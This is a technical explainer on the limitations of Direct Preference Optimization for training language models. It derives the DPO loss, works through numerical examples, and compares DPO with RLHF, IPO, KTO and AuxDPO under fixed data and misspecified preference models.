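# Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization: fixed preference data and the log-likelihood of preferences

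## How DPO learns from preferences, and what its critics say

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on records of which of two responses a judge preferred. Developers use it after pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to make the model more helpful or less likely to do harm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard technique. DPO needs no separate model to score responses, and the language model does not have to generate text while it trains. In the paper's tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as RLHF or better. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to get open-source versions of RLHF to work, and he calls DPO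 a breakthrough in accessibility.

Critics make two complaints about DPO. First, developers usually collect the preference data once, before training starts, and never refresh it. Second, DPO maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices, which may not be the same as what people value. Both complaints depend on details of the training procedure, so they are hard to assess without the mathematics.

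### Preference pairs and two-stage RLHF

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new date. The rejected one advises the student to give being busy as the excuse, since professors "have to deal with it". The label records only which response won. A dataset contains thousands of such pairs; one that Rafailov and colleagues used has 170,000 dialogues. People can label the pairs, though Lambert notes that most modern DPO relies on labels from a strong language model.

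RLHF uses the pairs in two stages. It starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers. They freeze one copy as the reference model and keep training another, called the policy. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response.

In the first stage, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score. The pairs contain choices and no scores, so the fitting needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

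$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the rule by imagining a fallible judge who perceives each response's true score plus a random error, then picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the formula above. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the chance.

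Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, a method called maximum likelihood. In practice, this means minimizing the average negative logarithm of each choice's probability across the pairs.

In the second stage the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The policy $\pi$ does not chase the score alone. Its objective is

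$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the constant beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

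### The derivation

DPO rests on the fact that the second-stage objective has an exact solution on paper. Lambert writes out the algebra line by line. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Put that into the objective, change the sign so that the problem becomes a minimization, and divide by beta. What remains is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(x,y)\big], \qquad q(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

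This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and $q$. The obstacle is that $q$ is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that, and adds only a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). So the best policy must equal the normalized $q$:

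$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring response ends up with 73% of their combined probability when beta is 1, and is favored by about 22,000 to 1 when beta is 0.1.

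The formula looks like a recipe, but nobody can follow it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are already about $10^{51}$ responses of ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around the sum by turning the formula inside out. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy. With $h_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio, which is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for response $y$, the result is

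$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and in the difference the term cancels. What is left of the score is the log-ratio times beta. This is the implicit reward, and it takes over the job of the reward model. The policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, replaces the unknown optimum, and the DPO loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ follows:

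$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\Big),$$

averaged over the dataset. The quantity in the large brackets is the margin. It is the only thing about a pair that affects the loss.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality: for every reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that implies the same preferences and the same best policy. In theory, then, DPO and RLHF should lead to the same policy, but in practice they can lead to different ones. Zeng and colleagues point out that the last step drops the requirement that the policy be the exact optimum for some reward, so the DPO loss has minimizers that RLHF would not reach.

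Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters $\theta$ raises it fastest, and steps the opposite way. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

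The terms in square brackets push the likelihood of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. They are multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response above the preferred one and shrinks towards zero as the margin in favour of the preferred response grows. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

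### One pair, worked through

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the modelled chance of the recorded choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.693.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and, partway through training, the preferred reply to the student has a log-ratio of +3 and the rejected reply has one of −2. The policy is then about 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred reply, and about a seventh as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.5. The modelled probability of the recorded choice is σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. The gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378, so the pair still has a fairly strong effect on the model's updates.

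With beta at 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5, a probability of 0.924 and a loss of 0.079, which leaves little room for the loss on this pair to fall further. A large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model because a small movement away from it is enough to bring the loss near zero.

Log-ratios of −4 and −9 would also give a margin of 0.5 at the original beta, and so the same loss, although the policy would be less likely than the reference model to write either response. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

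### Offline and online, off-policy and on-policy

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two distinctions that writers in this debate often confuse. One is between offline and online training, which depends on whether the dataset is closed. A team trains offline if it buys 50,000 labelled pairs in January and uses only those pairs until March. It trains online if its model writes two new replies at every step and a judge compares them immediately.

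A response is on-policy if the current version of the model wrote it, and off-policy if it came from another source, such as a different chatbot, a human expert or an earlier version of the same model.

Online data is usually on-policy and offline data is usually off-policy, but there are exceptions. A team that kept collecting new labels on responses from another company's chatbot would have online, off-policy data. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model writes the responses before training. Those pairs are on-policy at the first step, when the policy and the reference model are the same, and become increasingly off-policy as the policy changes.

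Their own experiments were further from the ideal. The summarization pairs came from a different, though similarly trained, model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity they did not know. For the dialogue task, they partly compensated by first fine-tuning their starting model on the preferred responses, so that the reference model would more closely resemble the model that produced the data.

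### The criticism of fixed data

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that the datasets used by DPO and related methods are usually "collected ahead of training and never updated". They add that the responses often come from another model, and that even when they don't, the data becomes off-policy as the model being trained changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, call this a major drawback and add that fixed data can reinforce undesirable behavior of whichever model wrote the responses.

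The student's email shows why this could be serious. Training on pairs like that one teaches the model to apologize, and halfway through training it may have started to answer with four paragraphs of apology. A person who gave advice this way would soon learn from readers' objections. But the dataset has no pair comparing a short apology with a long one, because the model that wrote the responses never produced long ones. DPO keeps widening the margin on the old pairs. The more training changes the model, the less the pairs resemble what it now writes, and the mistakes that training creates are the least likely to be labeled.

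Responses from other models or earlier versions of the same model can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues observe that such off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, whereas on-policy training works on what the model already does. A model that never writes a good proof, for example, cannot learn much from comparing its own bad ones. The criticism concerns the usual practice of training on a fixed dataset, a convenience that made DPO popular, rather than the DPO loss itself. Kim and colleagues study an online version that keeps the standard loss and is hardly more complicated than the original: the current policy writes a batch of response pairs, a judge labels them, the loss updates the policy, and the cycle repeats.

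### The criticism of the objective

Fresh pairs would not address the other criticism, which concerns what DPO maximizes. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts maximizing the utility of what a model writes with maximizing "the log-likelihood of preferences", and proposes a loss based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. The likelihood measures how well a policy's implicit rewards predict the choices in the preference data, but people do not use a language model to predict their past choices.

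A choice between two responses also leaves out much of what the chooser thought of them. Somebody who finds both useless still has to pick one, and the resulting pair looks the same as one from somebody who was delighted with both and slightly preferred the first. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, notes that DPO gives every pair equal weight, although labels can record more than a bare choice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged, so no number of pairs can show whether people were happy with the responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that two reward functions can imply the same preferences and the same best policy but still differ in how much value they imply the responses have for the person reading them.

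Preference labels can also misrepresent which response is better. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. If the labels come from such a judge, a policy that fits them better will tend to write longer, more repetitive text.

A natural defence of DPO is that it uses likelihood only to estimate a reward from judges' choices, and that in the derivation the policy maximizes this reward. Kim and colleagues state that if the Bradley-Terry model is true, learning the real preference probabilities and learning the best policy are the same task. This is a good defence, but it depends on the conditions in dispute: that judges choose as the model assumes, that there is enough data of the right kind, and that the score behind the judges' choices is the thing worth maximizing.

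The two complaints may also be more closely related than they seem. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) accept that online methods generally do better, but argue that whether a method is online or offline is incidental to maximizing human utility.

### What belongs to DPO and what it shares

Much of this applies to RLHF as well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes maximizing the likelihood of human labels as the common way to learn a reward function, and cites examples going back to 2017. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that "current methods" in general maximize this likelihood. Zeng and colleagues treat the Bradley-Terry assumption as common to RLHF and DPO. The objection that choices are a poor guide to value therefore applies to ordinary reward models as much as to DPO.

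The criticism of fixed data separates DPO from RLHF less clearly. RLHF is online in the sense that the policy keeps writing new responses, but Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, stress that the reward model scoring them comes from the same fixed pairs that DPO would use. RLHF adds no new human judgments, only the reward model's estimates for responses that nobody has compared, and these estimates become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data. In the example of the endless apology, RLHF would at least produce the four paragraphs and score them, but the score might not be low.

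| Method in its basic form | Responses that update the policy | Source of the judgement | What fits the recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | Written before training | Labels from before training | The policy |
| Two-stage RLHF | Written by the current policy | A reward model fitted to labels from before training | The reward model |
| Online DPO | Written by the current policy | A judge who labels during training | The policy |

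Two differences remain between ordinary DPO and RLHF. DPO never tests the policy on new responses that the policy generates, and it uses the same network to generate responses and to score them. Because one network does both, training can improve the score for a pair without making the preferred response more likely to be generated.

Several kinds of evidence help assess DPO's limitations. Mathematical analysis can show what the loss permits under stated assumptions. Studies of human judgement can test whether people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and measurements inside trained models can track how probability shifts between responses. Controlled experiments change one factor at a time. Comparisons of whole training pipelines are closest to real use, but they make it hardest to tell which factor caused a result.

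## Mathematical analysis of the preference likelihood

For a single pair that many people have judged, the DPO loss has an exact minimum. Suppose a share $p$ of them choose response A over response B, and write $m$ for the margin of A over B. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

and its derivative is zero where $\sigma(m) = p$. The best margin is therefore the log-odds of the choice:

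$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 60% of people choose A, the best margin is 0.41. At 80% it is 1.39, and at 99% it is 4.60. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for predictors of any form, given unlimited data. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, fitting the likelihood recovers how often people choose one response over another, but it does not determine how probable either response should be.

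### What the margin leaves open

The loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same loss as the +3 and −2 in the earlier worked example. With −5 and −10, both responses lose probability to responses outside the pair, for which the loss has no term.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the same freedom. There are three possible responses, each with a probability of one third under the reference model, and the data compare only the first two. The data fix the ratio between those two probabilities, but the third response can have a probability of 1% or 99% without changing the loss. If the comparisons connect all the responses, the ratios determine the whole policy, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A language model has too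 many possible responses to a prompt for any dataset to come close to connecting them all.

Wills and colleagues show that a low loss keeps contextual preference accuracy close to the best achievable. They define this accuracy as the share of judgments that agree with the direction in which training moved the probability ratio between the two responses. The shortfall from the best achievable accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore means a shortfall of at most 20 percentage points, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 5 points requires an excess below about 0.001. Wills and colleagues point out that the policy may still give the rejected response the higher probability, because the guarantee covers only the change relative to the reference model.

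Two-stage RLHF doesn't have this gap in the same form, because its second-stage objective includes a score and a KL penalty even for responses that appear in no preference pair.

### Unanimous labels and the IPO remedy

When everybody prefers the same response, the best margin $m^*$ is infinite, because the log-odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Azar and colleagues showed that $\beta$ then has no effect on the optimum. The best difference between the two log-ratios is $m^*/\beta$, which is infinite for any $\beta$. With two possible responses, one of which always wins, the DPO optimum gives the winner a probability of 1 even if $\beta$ is a million.

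Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer A and a developer asks three of them, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. If the developer asks only one person, the recorded preference is always unanimous, and 20% of the time it favors the response most people don't prefer.

Azar and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons among 1,000 responses that people like equally, so the right policy is uniform. By chance, some responses only won and many only lost. With weak regularization, DPO pushed the probability of the responses that only lost down to around $e^{-57}$, and a larger beta helped little. In a smaller version with 100 responses, DPO approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, so the error there came from scarce data rather than a permanent bias.

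The best margin for a recorded win is finite only if the win belongs to a cycle of preferences. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with one label each, no policy can satisfy all three preferences, because the margins around the cycle must add up to zero. The loss is lowest when each margin is zero. If a fourth response, D, lost to all three, the best margins over D would still be infinite. A dataset with one pair per prompt and one label per pair contains no cycles, so all its best margins are infinite, provided the model is flexible enough to treat the prompts separately.

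In theory, an ordinary reward model has the same problem, since it maximizes the same likelihood and its best scores are also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize. Stopping training early does protect against the problem, but how far the policy moves then depends on the training schedule as much as on beta.

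Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They first wrote down a general objective that maximizes some increasing function $\Psi$ of the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the log-odds for $\Psi$ gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. With the log-odds, raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO uses the plain probability instead, which cannot exceed 1. For a recorded pair, this leads to the loss

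$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h_\pi(x,y_w) - h_\pi(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

At a beta of 0.1, IPO's target for the difference in log-ratios is 5. The pair with log-ratios of +3 and −2 already meets this target, so IPO would leave that gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it. In the example with two responses and a certain winner, a uniform reference model and a beta of 1, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62%. At a beta of 0.1 it gives 99.3%, and as beta grows the probability returns toward the reference model's 50%. Under IPO, beta therefore again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

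IPO, like DPO, restrains the ratio between two responses without restraining the probability of either, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. At a beta of 0.1, where the target difference in log-ratios is 5, log-ratios of −5 for the preferred response and −10 for the other meet the target exactly. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes too hard where the preferred response is only slightly better and too little where it is far better. The objection is fair for data with one label per pair, but with many labels the opposing targets average out. The best difference in log-ratios for a single pair is then $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, where $p$ is the share of labels favoring the preferred response. At a beta of 0.1, this is 1 for a 60% majority and 5 for a unanimous one. The IPO optimum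 also depends on which responses the developers chose to compare, because a response's score is its average chance of winning against the others in the sample. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows this dependence with an explicit formula.

### When the reference model outweighs the majority

Suppose now that the data are good: many people have judged the pair, and 60% of them prefer A. The optimal DPO policy may still write B more often. Theorem 4.3 in the KTO paper by Ethayarajh and colleagues gives the condition, and it follows from the best margin in two steps. The margin is beta times the difference between the log-ratios, so at the optimum

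$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right] = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by a fixed factor. With $p = 0.6$ and a beta of 0.1, the factor is $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model favors B by more than 58 to 1, the trained policy still favors B. For example, training reduces a 100 to 1 preference for B to 1.7 to 1. In log-odds, the threshold is about 4 nats (natural-log units).

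Four nats is a small difference between whole responses. A reply with 100 extra tokens, each with a probability of 96%, loses 4.1 nats from length alone. A larger majority raises the threshold, to 22 nats at 90%, and a larger beta lowers it. With a 60% majority and a beta of 1, the policy still favors B if the reference model favors it by more than 1.5 to 1. IPO's bounded target protects the policy from overfitting, but it also makes IPO less able than DPO to correct the reference model's mistakes. For a 60% majority at a beta of 0.1, IPO's optimum can overcome reference odds of only 2.7 to 1, and even a unanimous preference can overcome only about 150 to 1.

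Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arrived at the same threshold by another route. They write $\delta$ for the logarithm of a policy's odds of A over B, and ask when the RLHF optimum makes A more likely than B. The answer is

$$\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and substituting it gives the complement of the KTO condition. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in a common dataset were past the threshold.

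That figure mostly counts the pairs in which the reference model already gave the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. The standard deviation of $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ was 47 nats, and the average correction from the reward was 0.2 nats. A correction that small implies that judges pick the preferred response only 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. But even a 60% majority would give a correction of only 4 nats, which is still small compared with the standard deviation of 47 nats.

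Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the threshold. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if every pair is on the right side of it. This does not hold up. With exact choice probabilities and an unrestricted policy, the DPO optimum satisfies

$$\delta = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta},$$

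which is the RLHF optimum, whatever the sign of $\delta$. In the example with odds of 100 to 1, both methods end at 1.7 to 1 in favor of B. Azar and colleagues had already proved a more general version: the two optima coincide whenever some finite reward function fits the choices best, even if people do not choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Their proof puts no threshold on the reference model's odds.

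The problem is in the half of Yang and colleagues' proof that is meant to show that the objectives diverge. They take the RLHF optimum, shift a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and show that the DPO loss falls. The calculation counts only labels that favor the preferred response and omits those that favor the other. It also never uses the assumption that the pair is past the threshold, so the same steps would imply that the methods diverge even on pairs where they agree according to the other half of the theorem. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the algebra behind DPO holds for either sign of $\delta$, but they then place the DPO optimum at infinity, which is correct only when the labels are unanimous.

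So when the reference model outweighs the majority, DPO does what RLHF would do. Yang and colleagues themselves describe RLHF's preference for B as the right balance between reward and the KL penalty. An objection to that balance is an objection to the penalty, and it applies to both methods. A developer can address it by lowering beta or starting from a better reference model.

With one label per pair, the recorded $p$ is 0 or 1, so the factor $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$ is zero or infinite and the threshold disappears. If the label says A, the DPO optimum favors A over B by an infinite ratio, however strongly the reference model favored B. RLHF with the true reward would give a finite ratio and would still favor B if the reference model favored it strongly enough, so the two methods diverge on both sides of the threshold. RLHF with an unregularized reward model fitted to the same label would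 also give an infinite ratio. Even with ten labels per pair, chance can change the result substantially. At a beta of 0.1, moving from six votes for A to seven raises the factor from 58 to about 4,800, because the exponent magnifies any error in the estimated majority.

Yang and colleagues' theorem describes an infinite limit that no training run reaches, so their argument about what happens during training is more useful. The DPO gradient for a pair weakens as the margin grows, and a policy that starts with the preferred response far less likely than the rejected one needs a large margin just to make them equally likely. If the preferred response started one standard deviation (47 nats) behind, the margin would be 4.7 by the time the two were equally likely, and the gradient weight would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.009. If it started 100 times less likely, the weight would still be 0.39 at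 that point, so the slowdown matters only for pairs that start a long way behind. Yang and colleagues call such policies "trapped", which is a little strong because the gradient never reverses.

They also tested the effect by deliberately making the reference model worse, fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO models trained from these had length-corrected win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with a baseline's. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization, requires an extra margin that grows as the reference model's probabilities shrink, and models trained with it had win rates of 24% to 28%. This is good evidence that DPO struggles with a poor starting model, but it doesn't show that DPO departs from RLHF, because the test did not include RLHF.

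Ethayarajh and colleagues compare the threshold with the behavior of KTO, which increases the relative likelihood of the majority's choice at every update. The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets DPO's final policy against the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also moves towards A in the example, raising the odds of A over B from 1:100 to 1:1.7. But it stops there, whereas the KTO gradient in their two-response setting points towards A for any majority above 50%. They also note that DPO's implicit reward ranks A above B even when the policy is more likely to generate B. A developer who checks only the implicit rewards would count such a pair as learned.

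### Rewards that the policy cannot express

The analysis so far assumes a policy that can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and changing one to make a response more likely also changes the probabilities of other responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what DPO does when no setting of the parameters gives an implicit reward that matches the true one. The paper otherwise assumes ideal conditions, in which people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the data are unlimited, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

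Under these conditions DPO selects

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y \succ y')\,\|\,P_r(y \succ y')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, $P^*$ gives the true choice probabilities, $P_r$ gives those that $r$ implies, and $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the data compare $y$ with $y'$. In geometrical terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of expressible ones. If the true reward belongs to the set, the counts make no difference. If it doesn't, the projection makes errors somewhere, and the counts decide where.

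The example has one prompt and three responses: a middling one with reward 1, the best with reward 2 and the worst with reward 0. The policy has a single parameter $t$ and gives these responses probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, respectively. It starts at $t = 0$, where each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1. Any change in $t$ that makes the best response more likely makes the middling one less likely, so the policy cannot make both more likely than the worst.

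The three kinds of comparison therefore pull in different directions. Take a beta of 1. People prefer the middling response to the worst by a margin of 1, and the policy matches that at $t = 1$. They prefer the best to the worst by a margin of 2, which calls for $t = -2$, and the best to the middling by a margin of 1, which calls for $t = -0.5$. DPO settles on a compromise that depends on how often each comparison occurs. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the average reward falls below 1 when comparisons of the middling and worst responses dominate the data. Solving the example numerically shows by how much:

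| Method, with beta at 1 | $t$ | Middling | Best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, ten middling-worst comparisons to one of each other kind | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.896 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, any positive counts | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward, same policy class | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

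With the unbalanced counts, all the labels accurately record preferences, and most of them correctly rank the middling response above the worst. Yet training makes the best response the least likely of the three. The choice of counts matters even more at a beta of 0.1, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found best for DPO in most of their experiments. Training on the unbalanced data then puts about 98% of the probability on the middling response, for an average reward of 0.98, while training on equal counts puts almost 99% on the best response, for an average reward of 1.97. The failure occurs despite good coverage, since the reference model gives every response a probability of one third.

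RLHF cannot lower the average reward in this way if its reward model is accurate. Its objective is the average reward minus a penalty that is zero at the start, so any policy that improves the objective must raise the average reward by at least the size of the penalty. But a reward model that cannot express the true reward makes the same kind of count-weighted projection in RLHF's first stage. DPO differs in that the network must express the reward through its own probabilities, so limits on the output distributions it can represent also limit what it can learn about people's preferences.

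#### The AuxDPO repair

Gopalan and colleagues' solution, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response during training. Without constraints, these numbers could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only combinations that would not change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy. In the example, this means adding equal amounts to the middling and best responses. At a beta of 1, the implicit rewards of the three responses become $t + c$, $-t + c$ and 0. They equal the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 when $t = -0.5$ and $c = 1.5$. Because the fit is exact, the counts no longer affect the result.

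The table also shows why the analysis assumes a large beta. AuxDPO ends at $t = -0.5$, halfway to the RLHF optimum of −1.0. The method treats the set of expressible rewards as flat and the RLHF objective as quadratic. Both approximations are accurate only near the reference model, and a large beta keeps the policy there. At a beta of 10, AuxDPO gives −0.050 and RLHF gives −0.053. The failure of ordinary DPO in this example does not depend on these approximations, because the log-ratios lie on a straight line at any beta (apart from a constant that cancels). But the general guarantee for AuxDPO concerns policies that barely move from the reference model, and developers usually train with a small beta so that the policy can move.

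The repair, AuxDPO, outperformed DPO on real models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten possible answers each. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also beat DPO on two smaller models, though IPO beat both in one of those tests.

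These gains are consistent with the theory but do not confirm it. The practical version of AuxDPO adds two numbers for every pair, and these might help by absorbing the effect of mislabeled or unusual pairs that would otherwise distort the policy. The tests did not measure how far the true reward was from what each model could express, and they did not include RLHF, the method that AuxDPO is supposed to imitate. A model with 8 billion parameters is also far less constrained than a policy with one parameter. The three-response example proves that DPO can fail even with clean data and perfect training, but it does not show that large models often fail this way.

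### Choices that no scores can express

A larger network can narrow the gap that Gopalan and colleagues describe, but it cannot help if no set of scores fits the choices. Wills and colleagues measure this second kind of misspecification by adding the log-odds around a triangle of responses (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds are differences between scores, which cancel around the triangle, so the sum is zero. They also prove that if the sum is zero for every triangle, some set of scores reproduces the choices exactly.

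Preferences can break this rule without being circular. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1 in each case, so the Bradley-Terry model requires log-odds of 2 for A over C, or 88%. If people choose A over C only 73% of the time, their ranking is consistent, but no scores fit all three percentages. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores give 66%, 66% and 80%. Wills and colleagues show that the remaining loss grows with the average squared sum around the triangles, under some assumptions about how extreme the preferences are, and that adding parameters does not remove it.

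Reward models have the same limitation because they also assign one score to each response. Azar and colleagues' result implies that RLHF and DPO would share the same optimum here, provided the best-fitting scores are finite and the policy is unrestricted. Both methods would then be wrong about A and C by the same amount.

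## Mathematical analysis of learning from a fixed dataset

The three-response example from Azar and colleagues showed that the DPO loss does not constrain the probability of a response that appears in no pair. This can do harm even when the labels are accurate. Suppose the reference model writes responses A and B about half the time each and response C once in a million times, so C never appears in a preference pair. People like A and B equally, so training should not change their probabilities. Now suppose the log-ratios of A and B both fall from 0 to −1. The margin between them is still 0 and the loss has not changed, but A and B now share 37% of the probability and C has the other 63%. The pairs contain no evidence about whether C is an excellent answer or gibberish.

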